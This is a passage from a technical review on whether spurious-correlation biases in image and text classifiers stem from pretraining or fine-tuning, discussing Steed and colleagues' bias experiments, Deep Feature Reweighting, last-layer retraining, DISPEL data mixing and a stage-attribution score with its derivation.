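If finished models inherit their biases, then changing the pretrained model should change the biases after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, added noise to the numbers that represent words, or used SentDebias, a method that subtracts gender-related directions from those numbers:

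$$\hat h = h - \gamma \sum_j \langle h, v_j\rangle\, v_j,$$

where h represents a word, the vectors v are the gender directions and γ sets how much to subtract. After fine-tuning, they compared the biases of each altered model with those of ordinary RoBERTa across all the occupations or identity terms. A correlation of 1 means that the pattern of bias is the same.

| Change before fine-tuning | Correlation, biographies | Correlation, comments |
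|---|---|---|
| Random weights (no pretraining) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |

The results on the biographies support the fine-tuning view well. A model without any pretraining ended up with nearly the same pattern of bias as RoBERTa, so the biographies alone must be enough to produce it. SentDebias made little difference at any strength, and the model remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. However, the result for γ = 50 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a classifier could still detect gender at that setting. Setting γ to 1 removes the gender directions, but setting it to 50 reverses and greatly enlarges them.

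The results for comments are less clear. Noise and random weights both reduced the median bias somewhat, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. The model with random weights was also only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for RoBERTa, so the two models' errors are hard to compare. Correlations also show only whether the same groups fare worst, not how badly they fare, so halving every bias on the logarithmic scale that Steed and colleagues use would leave the correlation at 1.

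### Weighing pretraining against fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each source of bias contributes. In simplified form it is

$$\log B = \beta_1 U + \beta_2 D + \text{controls},$$

where B is the bias of the fine-tuned model, U the bias of the model before fine-tuning and D the skew in the fine-tuning data. For biographies, D is the share of people in an occupation whose biographies use "she". For comments, it is the share of an identity term's mentions that are toxic.

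Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explains most of the bias. A 10-point rise in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct classifications, while lowering the pretrained model's bias by about as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For comments, a 10-point rise in the toxic share of a term's mentions was associated with 6.3% more false positives, compared with 3.7% more for a rise of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's bias.

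Their more detailed results for comments weaken this conclusion. The 3.7% figure comes from a pool of models that includes some with added noise and some fine-tuned on altered data. For ordinary RoBERTa alone, the coefficients for pretrained bias and fine-tuning data are 0.59 and 0.65, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.07. The same increase of 0.1 in either one is therefore associated with about 6% more false positives.

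Steed and colleagues also argue that pretrained and final bias are correlated mainly because the pretraining and fine-tuning texts contain the same stereotypes. If so, the coefficient for pretrained bias should shrink once the regression controls for the fine-tuning data. For biographies, it falls from 0.04 to −0.07. For comments, it stays at 0.57, although adding the fine-tuning data raises the share of variation explained from 7% to 29%. An alternative measure of pretrained bias supports their argument better, giving a coefficient for comments of 0.29 with a standard error of 0.18, which is not clearly different from zero.

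### Rebalancing the data and deleting comments

If the fine-tuning data is the main cause, changing it should reduce the bias. Steed and colleagues found that it hardly helped. When they removed biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the pattern of bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). Deleting all toxic comments that mentioned an identity term gave a correlation of 0.99, and also deleting the non-toxic comments that mentioned one gave 0.93.

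Deletion worked only on a model without pretraining. The table shows how closely the bias of each fine-tuned model matched that of ordinary RoBERTa.

| | All comments kept | All comments with identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (reference) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either pretraining or the fine-tuning data alone can apparently produce much of the same bias, so an experiment that removes only one will make it look unimportant. This explains how skipping pretraining and deleting the relevant comments could each have so little effect. RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that it learned this association from insulting uses of the word on the web. If so, the model could make this error even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

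Deleting only the toxic comments that mention identity terms failed, which is more surprising. Every remaining comment with an identity term was harmless, so a model that treated the term as a sign of toxicity should have made errors during training and adjusted. The deletion may have failed because identity terms are fairly rare in the dataset and fine-tuning was short (three passes according to the main text, five according to the appendix). A shortcut also fades slowly in the two-weight linear model when the cue is rare.

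Steed and colleagues point out that including equal numbers of men and women does not change how people write their biographies. Biographies of female surgeons may emphasise different things from those of male surgeons, which could make them harder to classify even for a model that ignores gender. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments with BERT, a pretrained language model, and also found that rebalancing did not help. When they then removed the 75 words that BERT represents most similarly to "he" and "she", the bias fell for every occupation. If they removed these words from the test biographies too, as seems likely, the model had less information about gender. Removing the words may work well in practice, but the result does not show that the model had stopped using gender as a cue.

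Bias that survives such changes to the data may still come from the data rather than from pretraining. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) tested reweighting on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, where it judges whether two questions mean the same. RoBERTa still showed strong evidence of relying on individual words, and so did LSTMs, an older kind of language network, trained from scratch on reweighted data. The LSTMs could not have inherited the bias from pretraining, so the reweighted data must still have contained some cause of it.

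### Why the studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze most of the network's layers. Freezing explains only a small part of the disagreement. It affected the results of the yellow-square tests, but the other biases remained even when every layer was trainable.

Freezing layers also had a limited effect in other studies. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned only the last two transformer layers and the classifier of their X-ray model, the attention head still favoured the corner in 122 of the 123 affected pictures, compared with 121 when they fine-tuned every layer. But they used only 200 pictures, so both procedures may have trained the model too little to change this.

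Freezing the pretrained weights can even reduce an inherited bias. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to summarise news. They replaced the subject's name in Wikipedia biographies with one from another country. In one example, the text describes a French athlete, now called Naoki Tsukahara, and the summary says he was born in Tokyo. With full fine-tuning, 12.87% of summaries gave the nationality suggested by the name instead of the one in the text. With adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a frozen model, 6.71% did. The adapter model copied slightly shorter passages from the text, so more copying does not explain its lower rate. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) also found less political bias with adapters than with full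 fine-tuning.

Ladhak and colleagues also found that pretraining and fine-tuning can affect different aspects of a bias. Fine-tuning on cleaner news datasets made the errors rarer, but they still occurred most often for the nationalities that BART had associated most strongly with names before fine-tuning (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94). A developer would therefore attribute the bias to the fine-tuning data if they looked only at the overall error rate, and to pretraining if they looked only at which nationalities were affected.

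Whether the cue appears in the fine-tuning data explains more of the disagreement than freezing does. Wang and Russakovsky always fine-tuned on pictures of both men and women, so training could strengthen or weaken the network's use of gender. Salman and colleagues often left the cue out, as in the tests with no people or no yellow squares, and found that the pretrained model kept its bias. Steed and colleagues, on the other side of the disagreement, found the same when they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term.

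The experiment on gender and age still doesn't fit this view. It used 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice the 4,096 pictures that were enough for eyebags, and every layer was trainable, yet the bias remained. Frozen layers, an absent cue and a small dataset therefore can't explain this result.

Differences in training might explain why the two studies got different results. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the learning rate and weight decay with the lowest validation error, whereas Salman and colleagues used one fixed setting, about 200 training steps and a smaller network (ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50). The tasks also differed. Salman and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned their network on the same task, so it already had features for age that may have been mixed with gender, while Wang and Russakovsky's network had to learn a new attribute during fine-tuning. Repeating the age experiment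 with Wang and Russakovsky's training procedure would show whether the procedure or the task explains the different results.

Some of the conflict also comes from researchers comparing different things. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared language models before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches them to follow requests. In two model families, the biases before and after tuning had a correlation above 0.98, even though tuning had partly reduced the bias. The paper treats this as evidence that pretrained bias carries over. Steed and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that had started from different weights, and treated high correlations between them as evidence that pretraining matters little. Both correlations can be high if the pretraining and fine-tuning texts contain the same stereotypes.

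Researchers also draw the line between the stages in different places. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still recommends correcting bias before the final round of fine-tuning. It cites *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which corrects bias in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues see the 2020 paper as support for their own position, because that earlier round is itself fine-tuning.

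## The view that changing the last layer is enough

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed repairing a model that relies on a shortcut by replacing its last layer. They argue that a network trained on skewed data usually learns the core feature as well as the shortcut, and that the harm comes from the last layer, which gives the shortcut too much weight. If so, a new last layer should fix the model without the developer having to know whether the shortcut came from pretraining or the fine-tuning data.

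### Deep Feature Reweighting

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has two steps. The developer first trains the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data, without any information about groups. They then throw away the last layer and fit a new one from scratch on a small set with equally large groups, keeping every other layer frozen. For two labels, written +1 and −1, the second step is a logistic regression:

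$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,(w^\top h(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j| ,$$

where h(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers produce for example x, and m is the size of the balanced set. The last term is a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. It matters because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features, which is 2,048 for ResNet-50.

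Kirichenko and colleagues built the balanced set from the validation data by keeping every example in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. To use more of the data, they repeated this ten times with different draws and averaged the resulting weights. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune.

### Testing whether core features are present

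DFR can work only if the frozen features contain the core feature. To check whether they do, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the matching background. They then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
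|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched birds did very badly on ordinary pictures, but it classified birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It had learned features for birds, and the background was overriding them.

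These features may have come from pretraining rather than from the skewed data. All four networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many bird species. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, cite an earlier finding that retraining only the classifier of an ImageNet model gives about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. This doesn't affect DFR's usefulness as a repair, but it makes Waterbirds a poor test of whether networks learn core features from skewed data.

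The Dominoes experiments are a better test because the networks started from random weights. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new last layer on balanced data, which gave high accuracy for the digits and clothes but not the vehicles. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, networks with a new last layer did nearly as well on all three tasks as networks trained without the shortcut.

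One of their control experiments weakens the result for perfect correlations. They trained networks on only the top halves of the pictures, which don't contain the core feature, and then fitted a new last layer for the bottom halves. These networks scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Networks trained on whole pictures with a perfect correlation did about the same on the clothes and vehicles, so seeing the bottom halves in training may not have improved their features. They did clearly better only on the digits (99%). The evidence that ordinary training teaches core features is therefore much stronger when at least a few training examples break the correlation.

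### The results in 2022

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with ordinary training and with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had introduced along with Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss, and needs group labels for all the training data. The comparison included MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are the shortcut.

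| Benchmark | Ordinary training, worst group (average) | DFR, worst group (average) | Group DRO, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

DFR had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods compared on Waterbirds and CivilComments and came close to the best on CelebA, and it used group labels only for the validation data. Average accuracy fell by four or five points on three of the benchmarks. Some loss is expected because these averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right.

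The method did less well against the tendency of ImageNet models to classify by texture instead of shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on ImageNet pictures after an artistic-style filter had removed their original texture. On test pictures whose shape and texture suggested different answers, the share of answers that matched the shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training every layer on the filtered pictures raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% after retraining the last layer and to 60.3% after training every layer.

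### Neurons that respond to both cues

A new last layer can ignore a neuron that detects only the shortcut by giving it a weight of zero. A neuron that responds to both the shortcut and the core feature is harder to deal with. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found such neurons in a classifier of skin lesions (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*). In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers therefore pasted patches onto some pictures of malignant lesions to create this missing group for validation and testing.

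| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points on the group with the lowest accuracy before retraining. A different group had the lowest accuracy afterwards, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

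Le and colleagues then used heat maps to see which parts of a picture each neuron responds to. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others mainly to the patch. A third, mixed group responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch but switched to the patch when there was one. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, yet it kept some of these mixed neurons. It is unclear how many errors they cause, because the heat maps show only a few chosen examples and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

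Retraining the last layer may also have added a new shortcut. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the patch shortcut can't explain most of the errors on those lesions. After retraining, the model did much better on both labels when a patch was present. In both the balanced set and the test set, all the patches on benign lesions were real and all those on malignant lesions were pasted, so the new last layer may have learned to predict the label by telling real patches from pasted ones.

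A new last layer can also still work when individual neurons mix the core feature with the shortcut, because it computes a weighted sum of many neurons. If one neuron outputs the core feature plus the shortcut and another outputs the shortcut alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the core feature. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this idea on Waterbirds with a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). An ordinary linear classifier on the network's features reached 60.2% accuracy on the worst group. Keeping only the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird relative to the background raised this to 67.7%.

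Darbinyan and colleagues did much better with a linear transformation that gathered information about the bird into one set of numbers and information about the background into another. A classifier that used only the bird numbers reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when it used just their 20 main directions of variation. A linear classifier trained on balanced data reached 82.9%. A linear transformation followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a new last layer on the original features could in principle have given the same answers, but the right weights are hard to find. DFR's penalty may make them harder to find, because it pushes the classifier to use few neurons and cancelling a shortcut takes several.

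Cancellation fails when no weighted sum of the features separates the two cues, as may have happened with the yellow square.

### Which layers hold the shortcut

The last layer can't use information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting the new classifier choose features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the features the classifier selected came from late layers, so earlier layers seem to hold little that DFR misses on these datasets.

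*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* has the most detailed measurements, from 2025. The experimenters made a clean and a skewed version of each dataset and trained networks in which some layers learned from the clean version and the rest from the skewed one. Write E(f, c) for the error on clean test data when the features come from training on data f and the last layer from training on data c. The extra error that the skew causes then splits into two parts:

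$$E(\text{skewed},\text{skewed})-E(\text{clean},\text{clean}) = \underbrace{E(\text{skewed},\text{skewed})-E(\text{skewed},\text{clean})}_{\text{a clean last layer removes this}}+\underbrace{E(\text{skewed},\text{clean})-E(\text{clean},\text{clean})}_{\text{this remains}} .$$

In ImageNet-pretrained networks fine-tuned with a very strong correlation (127 of every 128 pictures skewed), a clean last layer removed between 67% and 88% of the error that the correlation added. For example, the skew raised a ResNet-18's error on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 18.2%, and a clean last layer lowered it to roughly 7.4%.

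Last-layer retraining works even though the experimenters conclude that no single part of the network contains the shortcut. In the reverse experiment, the features came from clean data and only the last layer learned from skewed data. Almost none of the extra error appeared on Waterbirds or on CIFAR-10 pictures with a digit blended into the corner, while up to 17.5% of it appeared on CelebA. Most of the extra error therefore occurs only when both the features and the last layer have learned from skewed data, so correcting either one removes most of it.

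DFR would probably give less favourable figures than these, because it fits the last layer on a small clean dataset after the rest of the network has been trained. The clean last layer used here was trained alongside the rest of the network on a full-sized clean dataset.

The depth at which the cue enters the features depends on the dataset. When the experimenters divided each network into six blocks, the corner digit entered mostly in the second to fourth blocks. For gender on CelebA, the fifth block accounted for about 60% of the effect in every network. A rule such as "retrain the early layers" is therefore unlikely to work for every shortcut.

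### Why retraining the last layer works

Earlier studies had reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data improves worst-group accuracy even when that data is as unbalanced as the training data. If so, balance could not be the main reason DFR works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, December 2025) investigated why this improvement might occur.

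The initial hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards the class average. The largest group dominates that average, so a classifier fitted to collapsed features would perform poorly on small groups. Features of held-out examples do not collapse in the same way, so training a new last layer on them might lead towards the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which some theory links to better worst-group accuracy.

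Their experiments did not support this. The ratio of feature spread within classes to spread between classes did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual training. The new last layer was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin on held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

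Hill and colleagues then tested group balance directly by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups. They did this separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the held-out data to the ordinarily trained networks. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when the held-out data was less balanced. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because worst-group accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size.

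Earlier papers reported gains without group balancing. Hill and colleagues argue that the methods in those papers balanced the groups indirectly. One method gives the two labels equal weight. On CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training pictures but 5.7% of the pictures of blond people, so giving the blond label half the total weight raises blond men's share of the weight to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, the same method drew its held-out data from the validation set, where the groups are already better balanced.

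Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example i a weight

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where β corrects for the size of the class, p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the right label, and γ sets how strongly to favour hard examples. With γ = 4, an example that the network gave a 10% chance counts about 25 times as much as one in the same class that it gave 90%. Since a network that uses a shortcut tends to fail on the small groups, this increases their weight without anyone having to label them.

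When Hill and colleagues used neither kind of balancing, last-layer retraining did no better than ordinary training on any of their four benchmarks. Its main advantage is that the developer has to balance only the held-out data and retrain only one layer. Hill and colleagues do not explain why ordinary training learns both core and shortcut features, or exactly how better balance shifts weight from the shortcut features to the core ones.

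### Mixing balanced and biased data

A balanced set can be no larger than its smallest group allows. With ten pictures per group on CelebA, DFR has 40 examples from which to fit 2,048 weights. Xue and colleagues developed DISPEL to make better use of such a small set by mixing it into a larger biased one. The method goes through the biased set and, with probability α, replaces each example x with

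$$\tilde x = (1-s)\,x + s\,x' ,$$

where x′ is a random example with the same label from the balanced set and s sets how much of it to mix in. If the balanced set has no example with that label, x′ can be any example from it. The label of x stays the same. The developer can mix features and retrain the last layer, or mix the original inputs and fine-tune the whole network. Setting s to 0 uses only the biased data, and setting both α and s to 1 uses only the balanced data.

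Xue and colleagues analyse the choice of s in a linear model with two labels, +1 and −1, where the cue agrees with the label with probability p. If every example is mixed, the average product of cue and label is

$$(1-s)(2p-1).$$

For p = 0.95, this falls from 0.90 without mixing to 0.45 at s = 0.5. But each balanced example now appears in many mixtures, so the model can fit the random noise in those few examples and learn less from the core feature. The table uses the weights from their proof for p = 0.95, with the noise and penalty settings from their illustration. The error is the mean squared error on examples whose cue contradicts the label.

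| s | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | Error when the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (biased data only) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 1 (balanced data only) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

More mixing steadily reduces both the shortcut weight and the core weight, so the error is lowest at an intermediate amount of mixing. The best s is higher when the correlation in the biased data is stronger. In this example, mixing is far better than using the biased data alone but only slightly better than using the balanced data alone.

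The benchmark results follow a similar pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy with a new last layer. "Small" means 10 examples per group on Waterbirds and CelebA and 20 on CivilComments, and "full" means as many as the smallest group allows.

| Source and size of balanced set | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data, full | DFR | 91.8% | 87.3% | 70.1% |
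| | DISPEL | 92.8% | 88.5% | 71.0% |
| Validation data, small | DFR | 81.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| | DISPEL | 89.4% | 86.6% | 70.0% |
| Training data, full | DFR | 90.4% | 80.1% | 65.0% |
| | DISPEL | 90.2% | 80.8% | 70.1% |
| Training data, small | DFR | 87.2% | 78.2% | 65.6% |
| | DISPEL | 89.2% | 83.1% | 71.2% |

With a full balanced set from the validation data, DISPEL gained only about a point, which is within or close to the variation between runs. It gained 8 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA when the balanced set was small. However, the method needs somewhat more group labels than the small sets contain. On CivilComments, for example, Xue and colleagues used the rest of the validation data to choose α and s, and used worst-group accuracy on that data to decide when to stop training.

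Fine-tuning the whole network with DISPEL outperformed retraining only the last layer in one setting, CelebA with training data. There, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.2% with ten examples per group to 87.6% with 100, while a new last layer reached at most 83.1%. On Waterbirds with training data, full fine-tuning did worse than a new last layer, at 79.5% to 86.7%. With validation data, it also had no advantage, reaching 89.3% with the small set and 90.6% with the full one.

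### When the cue appears in only one class or not at all

A network can keep relying on a spurious cue even after every picture containing it is deleted from the fine-tuning data, so Xue and colleagues instead mix the cue into every class. If a network associates flames with lighters, they blend pictures of lit lighters into pictures from all the other classes, so that a flame no longer predicts any particular label.

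The proof that this works in a linear model has a gap because it assumes that the flame is equally strong in every mixed example. The flame's effect then can't be separated from the constant that the model adds to every score, so the equations have no unique solution and part of the old weight can remain. The conclusion holds if the flame's strength varies randomly between examples, as it would in real pictures.

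Xue and colleagues also tested the idea on a real network. They pretrained a ResNet-18 to separate tigers and tulips from leopards and tractors, then fine-tuned it on tigers and leopards only. After 400 passes over the data, it still classified about 80% of tulips correctly. When they replaced the right half of some tiger and leopard pictures with half a tulip, accuracy on tulips fell to chance, while accuracy on tractors stayed fairly high. Fine-tuning therefore removed the tulip feature, which appeared at random in both classes, but largely kept the tractor feature, which was absent from the fine-tuning data.

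The researchers fine-tuned every layer of the adversarially trained ImageNet network that linked flames with lighters and collars with ridgebacks. Replacing only the last layer would have cut the network's accuracy on pictures altered to fool it from 35% to about 24%. They added 180 pictures of lighters with flames to the fine-tuning data or, in a separate run, 24 pictures of ridgebacks with collars.

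| Fine-tuning method | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 76.9% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| Data without the cue | 26.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 66.8% |
| DFR's balanced data | 23.3% | 45.1% | 32.7% | 41.0% |
| DISPEL | 30.3% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

DISPEL did best on the pictures without the cue and lost less accuracy than the other methods on those with it. But gaps of 31 points for flames and 34 for collars remain, so it weakened these shortcuts without removing them. Xue and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet's training pictures, because the validation set has only 50 per class. Accuracy on new pictures could be lower.

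DISPEL's largest advantage came when a whole group was missing from the training data. Xue and colleagues removed every harmless comment that mentions Black people from the CivilComments training set, so all the remaining comments that mention them were toxic. They then mixed 100 toxic comments that mention Black people into the rest of the data. This gave harmless examples some of the features of a mention of Black people, even though no real comments from the missing group were available.

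| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9% | 90.7% |
| Group DRO | 18.4% | 90.0% |
| DFR | 18.2% | 90.2% |
| New last layer, biased data only | 21.8% | 91.0% |
| New last layer, the 100 toxic comments only | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| DISPEL | 62.8% | 91.6% |

Group DRO and DFR can only give more weight to existing examples, so neither could correct for the missing group. DISPEL could do so without lowering average accuracy, but only because the researchers already knew which cue to mix in. A developer who uses any of these group-based repairs has to know what the shortcut is, but doesn't need to know where it came from.

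## The view that each stage's effect must be measured

Replacing a model's last layer doesn't show the developer which part of training to change next time, and the evidence on where shortcuts originate differs from case to case. Zhang and colleagues propose finding the source separately for each model by estimating how it would behave without one stage's updates. They first released their method in May 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

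Later training can undo or amplify what a stage did, so comparing a model just before and just after the stage doesn't show the stage's effect on the final model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence of stages also can't separate a stage's own effect from the influence of what the model had already learned. The researchers therefore trained language models along five paths, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. One path ended there, and the others added preference training (DPO), reinforcement learning (GRPO), or both in either order. This design requires extra training for every path, whereas Zhang and colleagues want to estimate each stage's effect from the record of one run.

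### The effect of a stage

Let θ_K be the model's weights after all K updates, and let θ_K with the superscript −S be the weights that the same run would have reached without the updates in stage S. Choose a behaviour φ, such as the log-probability that the model gives to a label for input x. The stage effect is the observed behaviour minus the counterfactual one:

$$\tau_S(x) = \varphi(x,\theta_K) - \varphi(x,\theta_K^{-S}).$$

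Suppose the blond-hair network assigns a probability of 20% to "blond" for a picture of a blond man, and would have assigned 60% without one slice of the CelebA training. The effect of that slice on the log-probability of "blond" is ln 0.2 − ln 0.6, or about −1.1.

This definition concerns one particular run, with its own batch order and learning rate schedule. Datamodels instead describe how networks trained by a given procedure behave on average. The particular run is the relevant one for a developer who has to explain the errors of a model already in use.

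The definition doesn't specify how to skip a stage. When the stages are separate training jobs, Zhang and colleagues load the checkpoint from just before the unwanted stage and start the next stage from there, with a fresh learning-rate schedule. When the stage is a few updates in the middle of a run, they leave out those updates but let the schedule advance as usual. Either way, the counterfactual model gets less training in total, so it differs from the model a developer would get by replacing the stage's data with better data.

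Stage effects also need not add up to the total effect. If pretraining and fine-tuning would each have taught a model the same shortcut on its own, skipping either one changes nothing, so both effects are zero. The toxicity classifier that Steed and colleagues studied came close to this. The definition covers such a case because a stage can be any set of updates, including one that contains both sources of the shortcut. Whether an estimate accounts for it depends on how it combines the two sources.

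### Deriving the AA-Score

Zhang and colleagues call their estimate the Accountability Attribution Score, or AA-Score. Its derivation starts from the rule that changes the weights during training. They assume stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. At step k, the training program computes the gradient G_k, the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest, and then sets

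$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k + \lambda\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}.$$

The velocity v is a running total of past gradients in which older ones count for less. The momentum μ, often 0.9, sets how slowly their influence fades. λ is the weight decay, and η_k is the learning rate at step k.

Now suppose that step t had not happened. Immediately afterwards, the observed run differs from the run without step t by exactly what the step changed, in both the weights and the velocity:

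$$d_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} -\eta_t v_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1}-v_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both runs then process the same later batches, but they do so from different weights and so get different gradients. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. If the weights differ by a small amount u, the gradients differ by about H_k u. Putting this into the update rule shows how the difference between the runs changes at each later step:

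$$d_{k+1} \approx M_k d_k, \qquad M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I \\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I \end{pmatrix},$$

where I is the identity matrix. The Hessian comes from the observed run, so nobody has to carry out the run without step t.

The top-left block shows when a shortcut survives later training. Without momentum or weight decay, each step multiplies a difference in one weight by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss for that weight. In the two-weight model of fine-tuning, h is 0 for the absent cue, so the difference stays the same, and 1 for the random cue, so each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η.

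Momentum can make a difference grow at first. Take a single weight with a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and a curvature of 2. If a step moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 and the velocity from 0 to −1, then after one more step

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.09 \\ 2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.17 \\ -0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference in the weight has grown from 0.10 to 0.17 because the velocity keeps moving it in the same direction. An estimate that ignored momentum would leave out this growth. But when a new training job starts with fresh momentum, both runs begin with zero velocity, so the lower half of the difference should be zero at that point.

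Multiplying by the matrices of all later steps gives the estimated difference at the end of training. Let E_t be the half of it that concerns the weights. The gradient of the behaviour with respect to the final weights indicates how much a small change in each weight would affect the behaviour, so the estimated effect of step t is the dot product of that gradient with E_t. Zhang and colleagues then add up the effects of all the steps in a stage:

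$$\text{AA-Score}(S,x) = \sum_{t\in S}\nabla_\theta\varphi(x,\theta_K)^\top E_t .$$

E_t depends on the training run but not on the test input or the behaviour, so a developer can compute it once, add up the vectors for each stage and store the totals. Every new question then takes one gradient and one dot product per stage. This suits the search for shortcuts, since a developer may suspect a cue only months after training. If the model later goes through another stage, the developer has to carry the stored differences, including the velocity half, through the new steps.

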